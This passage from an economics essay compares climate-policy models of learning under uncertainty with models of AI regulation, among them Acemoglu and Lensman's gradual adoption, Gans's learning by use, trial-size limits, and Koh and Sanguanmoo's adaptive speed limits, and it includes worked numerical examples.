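where $V$ is the value of knowing the truth before the second period. The left side is the benefit of emitting slightly more. On the right are the expected harm, the loss from having less fuel to burn after good news, and the effect on the chance of learning. Below the present level of emissions $P'$ is negative, so the last term is also a reason to emit less.

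Van Wijnbergen and Willems give no numerical example, but one can be constructed with $\beta = 4$ and $\theta = 0.6$. Someone certain that people are responsible would emit 0.25 in each period, and someone certain of a natural cause would emit 0.5. A skeptic who ignores learning would emit 0.417, which is also the present level. If $\bar\varepsilon = 0.8$, a skeptic who takes learning into account should cut emissions to about 0.30, which gives a 29 percent chance of learning the cause. Raising emissions to 0.48 is also better than keeping them at 0.417, but the gain is less than half as large. If the weather is less variable ($\bar\varepsilon = 0.5$), the skeptic should cut first-period emissions to 0.24, slightly below the level chosen by someone certain that people are responsible.

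Experience suggests that cutting emissions can settle such arguments. In the 1960s people disagreed about whether industry was making Norway's lakes and streams acidic. Governments cut sulfur emissions drastically anyway, the acidity fell after several years, and few doubters remained.

The climate version of this experiment takes about 15 years because the weather obscures a change in the trend for that long. This estimate also assumes that a skeptic learns nothing from the existing record, which is generous to the skeptic. Emissions cuts can also slow other kinds of learning. Kelly and Kolstad proved that stricter climate policy makes it harder to learn how strongly the climate responds, because there is less warming to measure. This effect is tiny in Kelly and Tan's model, where the tail's probability after five years is 1.4 percent under a stricter policy instead of 1.3 percent.

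Another objection, based on Kolstad's argument about sunk capital, is that equipment for cutting emissions would be wasted if climate change had a natural cause. Van Wijnbergen and Willems answer that a temporary carbon tax would produce the same information without forcing anyone to buy such equipment.

### Skeptics of AI capabilities

An AI skeptic of the same kind is unsure whether more capable systems would be dangerous, and slowing development is a poor way to find out. Cutting emissions is a better test because the planet is already warming, and the two explanations for the warming imply different outcomes if emissions fall. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so if companies slow down and nothing goes wrong next year, both the worried and the unworried will have expected that result.

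In the symbols above, $\alpha$ is zero and $c$ is the use of advanced AI. The harmless world produces only noise, the dangerous one produces harm of $\beta c$ plus noise, and the probability of telling them apart is $\beta c/(2\bar\varepsilon)$. This probability rises with $c$, so restraint lowers it. For the climate, the reversible step also yields information, whereas information about AI comes from using it more, which may be irreversible. Some economists build their models of AI around this conflict.

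The argument works better for a harm that is already visible but whose cause is disputed. Suppose exam results fall after schools adopt chatbots, and skeptics blame something else. A school district could remove chatbots from half its schools for a year, compare the results, and bring the chatbots back if the skeptics were right. The district would learn less by doing nothing, and expanding chatbot use would expose more pupils to possible harm.

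An AI company can also test a model on its own computers before releasing it, and so learn about its abilities while exposing few people to them. There is no good equivalent for the climate. By Van Wijnbergen and Willems's reasoning, a skeptic who expects such tests to find nothing still has a reason to support them, as long as a surprising result would change the skeptic's mind. The same reasoning doesn't give skeptics an argument for a general slowdown.

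### Fast capabilities and slow evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. The climate models include the same two errors, but what the planner is trying to measure changes much faster in AI.

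Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, show how fast AI abilities can change. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anyone who assumed in March that this ability was years away would have been wrong within eight months. The 30-point difference between the setups also shows that a test can understate what a model can do.

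Other evidence has lowered concern. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence about misuse than a written exam because participants had to do the physical work, and it should reduce fears that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent biologists. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and it provides little evidence about what the same models could do for experts. The results also came out in February 2026, more than half a year after the models did. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to 70 percent or more in about as long.

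Both findings are about what models can do. Whether they will cause a catastrophe also depends on who uses them, whether the systems pursue harmful aims of their own, and how well other defenses hold. If a catastrophe requires some dangerous ability, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{ability}).$$

A capability test can settle the first factor and leave the second almost untouched. This makes a large difference in the first worked example, where waiting costs 2.5 at $r = 0.8$ and the early program costs 4. Suppose the 10 percent chance of danger consists of a 50 percent chance that the ability appears and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. A government that learns only about the ability will run the crash program half the time, and most of those times it will turn out to have been unnecessary. Waiting then costs

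$$0.5 \times (5 + 0.2 \times 20) = 4.5,$$

which is more than the early program. If the overall danger stays at 10 percent, waiting for news about the ability is the better policy only when the ability has less than a 40 percent chance of appearing.

Evidence on the second factor is harder to get, but one source is time without a disaster. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), society learns from the impacts of climate change or from their absence. With this learning, the carbon price no longer has to rise in step with income. But a year without a disaster is informative only if the disaster could have happened that year, so ten safe years with AI models that lacked a dangerous ability are weak evidence about the first model that has it.

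### Whether the warning comes in time

The worked example assumed that waiting always brings the news in time for a crash program. Suppose instead that, in the dangerous world, a usable warning comes before the harm with probability $q$. Otherwise the harm itself is the first news, and the government suffers the whole loss of 100. With $r = 0.8$, the expected cost of waiting is

$$2.5q + 10(1-q) = 10 - 7.5q.$$

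Waiting costs less than the early program's 4 only if $q$ exceeds 0.8. The original example, where waiting looked clearly better, therefore depends on a warning system that works more than four times in five. With $r = 0.3$, waiting costs $10 - 2.5q$, which is above 4 even if a warning is certain.

The required reliability depends on how likely the danger is. If its probability is $p$, waiting costs $p(100 - 75q)$ and the early program costs $2 + 20p$, which gives these thresholds for $r = 0.8$:

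| Probability of danger | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a usable warning exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 30% | 98% |

Someone who puts the danger at 2 percent can wait without expecting any warning, but at 30 percent they would need a warning to be almost certain. Two people can therefore agree about how well a crash program would work and still disagree about waiting, because the one who sees more danger needs to be far more confident of a warning.

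Whether a warning is usable depends on how long the response takes. Suppose that after a recognizable sign appears, the harm has the same chance of striking in each month that it has not yet struck. If the harm comes 24 months after the sign on average, a government that needs 24 months to pass a law will be in time only 37 percent of the time, and waiting costs about 7.2. To be in time four times out of five, the government would have to respond within about five months, or the sign would have to come nine years ahead of the harm on average. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have changed so fast that a nine-year lead is hard to count on, although a rising test score is not the same as approaching harm.

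False alarms also make waiting more expensive. If a harmless world sets off the alarm with probability $f$, the government will sometimes pay 5 for a crash program it doesn't need, which adds $4.5f$ to the expected cost. Even with $q$ at 0.9, waiting is the cheaper policy only if fewer than one in six harmless worlds set off the alarm. A government can't meet both conditions by making its alarm more sensitive, because a more sensitive alarm also goes off more often when there is no danger.

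Better measurement can improve both. Suppose $q$ is 0.6 and there are no false alarms, so waiting costs 5.5. If a testing office costs 0.5 and raises $q$ to 0.9, the total falls to 3.75, slightly less than the early program costs. The office is worth its cost here because it gives the government time to start a crash program, whereas in the first worked example it was worth its cost because it made the crash program work better.

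## Learning by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt AI if information about its dangers is free and arrives over time, whatever anyone does. This is learning by waiting, as opposed to learning by use, where knowledge comes only from developing or deploying the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, classify the model as one of learning by waiting alone.

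The economy has many sectors. Each uses either an old technology of quality $Q_O$ or a new, faster-improving one of quality $Q_N$. A sector that adopts the new technology produces $\alpha Q_N$ a year instead of $Q_O$, where $\alpha$ measures how well the technology suits that sector.

The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, an event that Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. After a disaster, sector $i$ suffers damage of $\delta_i Q_N$ a year for as long as it uses the new technology. Every sector can switch back freely before a disaster, but a sector that is using the new technology when one happens has probability $\eta$ of never being able to switch back. Their example is secondary schools that find chatbots harm learning but can no longer get rid of them.

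The planner decides only when each sector adopts. It can't slow the technology's improvement or pay for research that would make a disaster less likely or less harmful. The model can therefore inform decisions about limits to the use of AI, but not about how much a society should spend on safety research. Other work addresses safety research directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, examines the pace of AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

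### No news is good news

The planner starts with a probability $\mu(0)$ that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$, so after $1/\lambda$ years on average. A quiet year is certain in the harmless world and slightly less than certain in the dangerous one, so each quiet year makes the harmless world more likely. Bayes' rule gives

$$\dot\mu = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu), \qquad \mu(t) = \frac{\mu(0)e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu(0)e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu(0)}.$$

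Acemoglu and Lensman sum this up as "no news is good news". In their numerical example, $\mu(0)$ is 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to 13 percent after ten years without a disaster, 8.4 percent after twenty and 3.3 percent after forty.

### This year's gain against a permanent loss

A sector that uses the new technology gains $\alpha Q_N - Q_O$ this year. Against this, there is a chance $\mu\lambda$ per year that a disaster strikes and a chance $\eta$ that the sector is then stuck. A stuck sector loses the output it would have had from the old technology. It also suffers the new technology's damage in excess of its output, since the main model assumes that damage is at least as large as output. With a discount rate $\rho$, a stream that grows at rate $g$ is worth its present level divided by $\rho - g$. The sector should therefore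 adopt when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

In the example, the discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and half of the sectors using the new technology get stuck. The two technologies start out equally good, with $\alpha = 1$, and damage ranges from one to five times output across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting probability at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser harms.

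The table applies the rule when the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year. The old technology's output in the same year is set to 100.

| Quiet years so far | Gain this year | Expected loss if damage is 1 × output | If 3 × output | If 5 × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7 | 10.5 | 44.4 | 78.4 |
| 40 | 27.1 | 4.1 | 18.9 | 33.8 |

After 20 years, only the safest sectors should have adopted the technology. After 40 years, the medium-risk sectors should have adopted it too, while the most dangerous should still be waiting.

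The rule contains today's probability but no future ones. A planner who held the same probability today but expected never to revise it after a quiet year would make the same choice. Adopting now doesn't affect what the planner learns later, and a sector can still withdraw next year if no disaster has struck. The prospect of a lower probability next year therefore adds no quasi-option value to waiting this year. In Acemoglu and Lensman's equations, learning is equally fast however many sectors adopt, although they write that gradual adoption "enables greater learning". Gradual adoption helps by limiting how many sectors are unable to withdraw if a disaster strikes early.

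### Forty years or sixty

Solving the rule for $\delta_i$ gives the largest damage $L$ at which a sector should adopt:

$$L = \alpha + (\rho-g_N)\left[\frac{\alpha - Q_O/Q_N}{\mu\lambda\eta} - \frac{Q_O/Q_N}{\rho-g_O}\right].$$

$L$ depends on $1/\mu$, which in the example is $1 + 4e^{0.05t}$. This grows slowly at first and then faster, so adoption is convex, accelerating once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Under the theorem in the published paper, adoption eventually accelerates if a condition on growth rates holds. Acemoglu and Lensman's working paper (2023) had stated that condition the wrong way round.

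The model's result that adoption accelerates is less robust than its result that adoption is gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) includes a variant in which sectors differ in how much they gain from AI instead of in how much harm it could do. In that variant, learning tends to make adoption fast at first and slower later.

Acemoglu and Lensman try two growth rates for the new technology. They take them from a forecast that AI and other automation will add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. At 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years, and at 3.8 percent almost 60. The formula for $L$ also gives the earlier stages:

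| Year in which adoption reaches | New technology improves 2.6% a year | 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first sector | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors | 35 | 48 |
| Every sector | 43 | 59 |

These dates depend on $\lambda$, for which there is no direct evidence. If a disaster would take 10 years to arrive on average instead of 20, full adoption at 2.6 percent growth comes earlier, in year 32, because years without a disaster lower the planner's estimate of the risk faster. If it would take 40 years, full adoption is delayed until year 51.

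### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

The first sectors adopt the new technology earlier if it improves faster, because it outperforms the old one sooner. From about year 22, however, fewer sectors should be using it than if it had improved more slowly.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. First, damage grows with capability, so a sector stuck with a fast-improving technology suffers fast-growing harm. Second, faster growth makes the distant future a larger part of the total benefit, so a delay of a few years gives up relatively little of it. Both effects depend on $\rho - g_N$. Permanent net harm that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and of 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

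The second figure is so large because 3.8 percent is very close to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 5 percent and nothing else changes, the formula gives full adoption in year 36 for the slower technology and year 32 for the faster one, which reverses the order. Growth still closer to 5 percent would slow adoption again. The general result is therefore correct, but it does not hold for the paper's own two cases if the discount rate is one percentage point higher.

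The discount rate must also exceed the growth rate. Otherwise the value of future output is infinite and the planner can't compare policies. At the top of the forecast range, the new technology would improve by 5.6 percent a year, so the model doesn't work with a discount rate of 4 percent. For the same reason, it can't represent forecasts that AI will cause explosive growth.

The result also depends on damage growing with capability. In a version with fixed damage, in the *Online Appendix*, faster growth speeds up adoption, and adoption is much faster overall. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that proportional damage suits AI better, since disinformation does more harm when the system writes better. That seems right for misuse, but where better AI also improves defense, as it may in computer security, damage would presumably grow more slowly than capability. Faster growth also speeds up adoption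 in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

The planner is also risk-neutral, so it values a dollar equally in a rich economy and a ruined one. The example makes this assumption very questionable, because if every sector had adopted and a disaster trapped half of them, with average damage of three times output, the economy's net output would be negative. A risk-averse planner would presumably adopt more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion has a large effect in related work by the economist Charles Jones.

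### Taxes and temporary bans

Firms follow the same adoption rule as the planner but count only the damage that falls on them, $\gamma_i$, so they adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms whose own damage is the square root of the damage to society. By the formula, every sector would then be using the new technology by about year 30 at the lower growth rate and year 40 at the higher one, instead of years 43 and 59.

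A separate tax on use in each sector can correct this completely. Before a disaster, the right tax is

$$\tau_i = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta_i-\gamma_i}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N,$$

the expected harm that the firm ignores. In year 20 of the slower case, the most dangerous sector would pay a tax equal to 47 percent of the old technology's output, far more than the 12.7 percent it would gain by adopting. The tax falls as the planner grows more confident and rises as the technology improves. It eventually disappears only if $\lambda$ is larger than $g_N$.

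Sector taxes require detailed knowledge of the damage in each sector. A single tax for the whole economy requires less information, but it can only delay adoption and can't change the order in which sectors adopt. It can reproduce the best policy if the sectors that endanger society most also endanger themselves most. Disinformation on social media may be an exception, because it can harm democracy while making money for the platforms. If sectors that are more dangerous to society are less dangerous to themselves throughout the economy, the best single tax prevents all adoption until one date and then allows every sector to adopt.

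A temporary ban can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call their version a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with damage below some level choose freely and the rest may not use the technology until a set date. They prove that some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage. Combining it with a single tax is better still. To set the ban, regulators need only a rough idea of where the worst harm could occur, such as the list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act.

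### When silence is poor evidence

Most of the adoption in the example happens because years without a disaster reassure the planner. If the planner learned nothing from those years and the probability stayed at 20 percent, the first sector would adopt in year 37 instead of year 18 at the lower growth rate. The most dangerous 30 percent of sectors would never adopt.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information arrives equally fast whether every sector uses AI or none does. They defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. The case for delay is weaker if people discover harms only through use, as in Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*.

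A separate problem is that the rate $\lambda$ is constant. By year 59 of the faster case, the new technology is almost three times as good as the old one, and a disaster would do far more damage than in the first year. But in the dangerous world, a disaster is no more likely than it was in the first year. If a danger appears only above a level not yet reached, quiet years are no evidence about it, as in Gerlagh and Liski's climate model.

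AI companies expect capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of one as a level that signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" under existing safeguards.

Suppose that a disaster is impossible until year 20, when the technology passes such a threshold, and that $\lambda$ is 0.05 from then on. A planner who uses the original equation will be too confident from the start:

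| Quiet years so far | Probability by the original equation | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 20% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 20% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 3.3% |

At the lower growth rate, this planner has 22 percent of sectors using AI in year 28, when a planner with the correct probability would still allow it in only the very safest. This planner allows AI in the most dangerous sectors in year 43, about fifteen years too soon.

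A planner who suspects a threshold but isn't sure of it should still learn something from years without a disaster, though less than one who rules a threshold out. If half of the original 20 percent probability comes from a danger that could strike from the start and half from one that can strike only after year 20, the probability after 20 years without a disaster is about 15 percent. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the danger that could not yet have struck.

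Harm may also become visible only some time after a threshold is crossed. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study this delay for a planner who pushes a quantity such as greenhouse gases or infections to untried levels, without knowing which level will trigger a catastrophe. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, analyze a similar problem, in which passing the threshold makes a catastrophe more likely. Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe. In years without a visible catastrophe, this probability falls if the planner stops trying new levels but can rise if the planner continues.

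A small change to Acemoglu and Lensman's equation captures this. Let $\mu$ be the probability that AI has already passed a dangerous level, and let $h$ be the chance per year that it does so if it has not yet. Then

$$\dot\mu = (1-\mu)(h - \lambda\mu).$$

With $h = 0$ this is the original equation. With $h$ at 1 percent and $\lambda$ at 0.05, a planner who starts out certain that AI is safe should put the probability that it is dangerous at 12 percent after 20 quiet years and 17 percent after 40. Quiet years lower this probability, $\mu$, only when it is above $h/\lambda$, which is 20 percent here. Nobody has a good estimate of $h$. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities.

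A government that sets a fixed end date for a ban assumes that the technology will become safer to use as time passes. If danger depends on capability, the government could instead lift the ban for models no more capable than those that have been used for a long time without incident, and keep it for stronger ones.

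## Learning by use and speed limits on AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, news about AI's dangers arrives equally fast whether or not anyone uses AI, so the planner loses no information by banning it. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the opposite assumption in *Economic Policy* in 2025. If people can discover harms only through real use, a society that delays adoption learns nothing from the delay. Adopting AI faster can then be the better policy, because people can find and correct the harms sooner.

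### A model in which use brings the news

The planner in Gans's model chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit $b$ per period. The technology is harmful with probability $\mu$, in which case each unit also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The planner discovers the harm after the first period with probability $x_1$, the amount of first-period adoption, so discovery requires some adoption. The second period counts for $\delta$ times as much as the first.

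Suppose that adoption is reversible, so a planner who discovers harm can stop using AI. An extra unit of early adoption raises the chance of that discovery by $\mu$, and the discovery saves $d-b$ in the second period. The information is worth $\delta\mu(d-b)$, in addition to the immediate expected gain of $b-\mu d$. A planner who thinks AI worthwhile on average adopts it fully anyway. One who thinks it harmful on average should still adopt it fully if

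$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b>0, \quad\text{or}\quad \mu<\frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}.$$

The first two terms are the expected loss in the first period, and the third is the later gain if AI proves harmless. With $b=1$, $d=4$ and $\delta=0.9$, a planner who can never learn adopts AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. One who learns by use adopts it up to 39 percent. (Two thresholds in the January 2024 draft contain slips, so the figures here come from its objective functions.)

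If adoption is irreversible, the planner can respond to bad news only in the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. For a planner who will adopt fully after a quiet first period, the expected value becomes

$$(x_1+\delta)(b-\mu d)+\delta\mu(d-b)\,x_1(1-x_1).$$

The last term is the value of information. It is zero without early adoption, because the planner learns nothing, and zero with full early adoption, because the planner can no longer change anything. It is largest when early adoption is one half.

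The table uses the same numbers to show the best first-period adoption. For learning by waiting, a period of waiting is assumed to have a 50% chance of revealing that a harmful technology is harmful.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0 |
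| 28% | 0 | 100% | 42% | 0 |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits the case where learning comes from waiting and adoption is reversible, which gives the same answers as no learning. Learning by use makes an optimist more careful if adoption is irreversible (the 20 percent row) and a mild pessimist bolder (the 28 percent row). Both choose a partial rollout. The case for full acceleration therefore requires assuming that only use is informative and that society can withdraw afterwards.

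### When the first harm is permanent

Even the reversible case depends on the assumption that the damage stops when use stops. This is at least partly true of the harms Gans has in mind (job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks), but not of a disaster that kills people or puts a dangerous system beyond anyone's control.

Suppose that full adoption of a harmful AI also causes a single permanent loss of 100 in the first period. A planner who never learns should now adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 1.77 percent, while one who learns by use should adopt it only if the probability is below 1.81 percent. Learning raised the threshold by 14 percentage points when the harm was temporary, but it raises it by only about 0.04 points here, because most of the loss has already happened by the time the planner discovers whether the AI is harmful.

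Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the article for general readers, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people learn about harms during it. It applies this conclusion to slowing AI research as well as adoption, but the article's model doesn't support that because it includes only adoption. A pause on training stronger AI systems would leave existing ones in use, and people would keep learning from them. The 2023 open letter that prompted Gans's work asked for such a pause, of at least six months, on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also asked laboratories to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which is a different purpose from waiting to learn about harms.

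Gans's premise is more convincing for harms that depend on how people respond to AI. Laboratory tests predict real effects well when the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory, as it largely does for drugs and building materials. They are less accurate when people change their behavior in response to a technology. Chatbots in schools may demotivate students by making it easy to cheat on exams, but they may also tutor those students individually over several years, and a short test would detect only the first effect. A laboratory can, however, test whether a model helps someone write a computer virus.

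In the newspaper commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) draws a more cautious conclusion than the reversible model implies. He recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited, and investments that make adoption easier to reverse. He also suggests funding several different approaches to building AI, so that regulators can switch to another if they find the dominant one harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and the industry then stayed with it.

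Not all such investments strengthen the case for fast adoption. Programs that lower $d$, such as better defenses against cyberattacks, make AI safer to use but also reduce $\delta\mu(d-b)$, the value of discovering harm early. A government that can limit the damage therefore has less need to adopt AI quickly to discover harm.

### Limited trials before general release

Full adoption is the best experiment in Gans's reversible model because information rises only in proportion to use. If a small trial is disproportionately informative, the planner can learn without exposing everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build their model on this assumption. A developer may release an algorithm to $m$ of $N$ people in the first period, and the trial produces information with probability $(m/\kappa)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1 and $\kappa$ is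 the number of users that makes an answer certain. If the expected harm of immediate release exceeds the benefit, the best size for the trial is

$$m=\kappa\left(\alpha\Lambda\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$. $\Lambda$ is the discounted benefit per person of knowing the answer before general release, divided by the expected net harm per person in the trial.

With the numbers from the table but a 50 percent probability of harm, each unit of early use has an expected loss of 1. Knowing the truth is worth $0.9\times0.5\times1=0.45$, so $\Lambda$ is 0.45. Gans's planner would not adopt AI at all. If $\alpha$ is one half and only a trial on the whole population gives a certain answer, the best trial under the formula covers 5 percent of people and has a 22 percent chance of revealing whether AI is harmful. If a tenth of the population is enough for a certain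 answer, the trial should cover a tenth.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage policy is optimal. When expected harm is low, the regulator allows general release at once. Otherwise it limits the developer to a trial of the size described above, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the algorithm for everyone or order its withdrawal. Developers always use the whole trial quota because they would have preferred a larger one.

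The case for a limit instead of a tax rests on disagreement. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes work because firms and the planner agree about the probability of disaster. Suppose instead that the regulator puts the probability of harm at 30 percent and the developer puts it at 5. If the developer must pay for all damage, it expects a bill of 0.2 per unit against a benefit of 1 and releases the algorithm, although the regulator expects damage of 1.2. The regulator could charge for expected damage in advance and adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs. But optimists would owe more, so every developer would pretend to be worried. A limit on the number of users works without anyone having to reveal a belief. (A tax that confiscates all revenue above the limit would work too, but that is a limit under another name.)

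These results depend on several assumptions:

- The regulator can reverse the release after the trial.
- Developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, and no argument changes their minds.
- The regulator's own beliefs are the right standard for judging welfare.
- Harm per user in the trial equals the long-run harm plus an error that averages zero.

The last of these is doubtful for harms that appear only when many people use a system. If chatbots distort elections only once half of all voters rely on them, a trial on 5 percent of people will give false reassurance.

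Guerreiro and colleagues model irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. Trials are then pointless, so the regulator either allows or forbids each algorithm. This conclusion is too strong, because Gans's irreversible model shows that a partial rollout can be worthwhile if only the people who have already adopted are locked in. But the all-or-nothing model is more accurate for a danger that spreads from a single user to everyone.

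Regulators already use trials of this kind. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people had at first thought it implausible that AI firms would restrict a release to learn about social risks. Project Glasswing shows that firms will sometimes run trials voluntarily, but in the model a developer chooses a larger trial than society would want because it bears only part of the harm.

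### Learning from scale and from time

People learn both by use and by waiting, and they may need both to discover a slow side effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two in *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026). In each period of their model, a firm chooses a technology level, which may represent the scale of development or deployment, and it can never lower that level. A higher level benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is dangerous. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator at every level and date. It is also more willing to take risks, because it escapes part of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

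To set an adaptive speed limit, a regulator first works out what level she would choose at each date, given any news she might have received, if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. These levels become caps on the firm, which can choose any level up to the current cap without paying tax but cannot exceed it. The cap can rise as the regulator learns, and in each period the firm can move up only as far as the next cap. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends the same general approach as the default for new technologies, with rules that officials update as they learn.

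A small invented example shows how the cap works. A technology can have any level from 0 to 10. With probability 0.7 it is good, and each level is worth 1 a year to society and to the firm. Otherwise each level does 3 a year of harm to society, of which the firm bears only 1. Everyone learns whether the technology is good after a year at level 2 or above, but only with probability 0.25 after a year below level 2. Benefits and harms in the second year are weighted at 0.9 of those in the first, and in that year the regulator lets the level rise only if the technology has been shown to be good.

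| Level in year one | Chance of knowing the truth by year two | Expected value to society | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 100% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 100% | −3.8 | 7.6 |

Without regulation, the firm goes straight to level 10. Everyone also learns there whether the technology is dangerous, but too late to act on it. A one-year pause is safe, but the regulator usually learns nothing from it and then has no grounds for lifting it. The best policy caps the level at 2 in the first year, then raises the cap to 10 after good news or keeps it at 2 after bad news. This reduces society's second-year loss from a dangerous technology from 30 to 6, but society loses 8 in the first year if the technology is good.

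This result again depends on how much harm the first use can do. If a dangerous technology at level 2 would also cause a single permanent loss of more than about 9, the best cap in the first year is zero.

### Why a slower firm does no damage in the model

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem, a regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much it likes risk, and she judges each policy by its worst-case result. The adaptive speed limit guarantees her at least as much as any combination of taxes, subsidies and limits.

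One half of the proof is that the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can do better than the plan she would have chosen herself. She therefore cannot guarantee more than 4.3 in the example.

The other half shows that a better-informed firm never brings her below that figure. Under the cap, the firm can depart from her plan only by going slower. Suppose it privately comes to believe that the probability of danger is $p$. One more level is worth $(1-p)-p$ a year to the firm, so it holds back if $p$ is above 50 percent. The same level is worth $(1-p)-3p$ to society, which would want to hold back from 25 percent. Whenever the firm prefers to go slower, society gains from it as well. In general,

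$$V_{\text{slow}}-V_{\text{fast}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{g'(0)}\,\bigl(U_{\text{slow}}-U_{\text{fast}}\bigr),$$

where $V$ is society's expected payoff, $U$ is the firm's, and $g$ is the upward-bending curve that turns society's payoff into the firm's. (At zero, the slope $g'$ is the one on the side of gains.) The rest of the proof extends this comparison to later periods. A firm that stays low keeps the option of never going higher, and if the firm values that option, the regulator gains from it too.

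The argument fails for a firm that is more cautious than society. A company that would pay for every injury from a new vaccine but collect only a small part of the benefit may go too slowly, and a speed limit would not make it go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumptions exclude such firms. Excluding them seems reasonable for companies racing to build the most capable AI, but less so for a hospital deciding whether to use it.

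The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to her policy once events were under way. Many other policies give the same worst-case guarantee, such as a speed limit with a reward for firms that go all the way up to it. But the regulator would later want to cancel the reward, because it encourages a firm with bad private news to keep going. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain adaptive speed limit is the only one of these policies that she never has reason to abandon. The firm also can't gain by slowing down in the hope of softer rules. The theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so it doesn't apply if an election changes them.

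### When a little learning is worse than none

A regulator still needs a hard limit even if a firm promises to learn as it goes. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model learning by use alone. They find that, without such a limit, the kind of learning that harms the regulator most is one they call weak optimism. Each step without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, just enough for it to continue but not enough to justify continuing from society's point of view.

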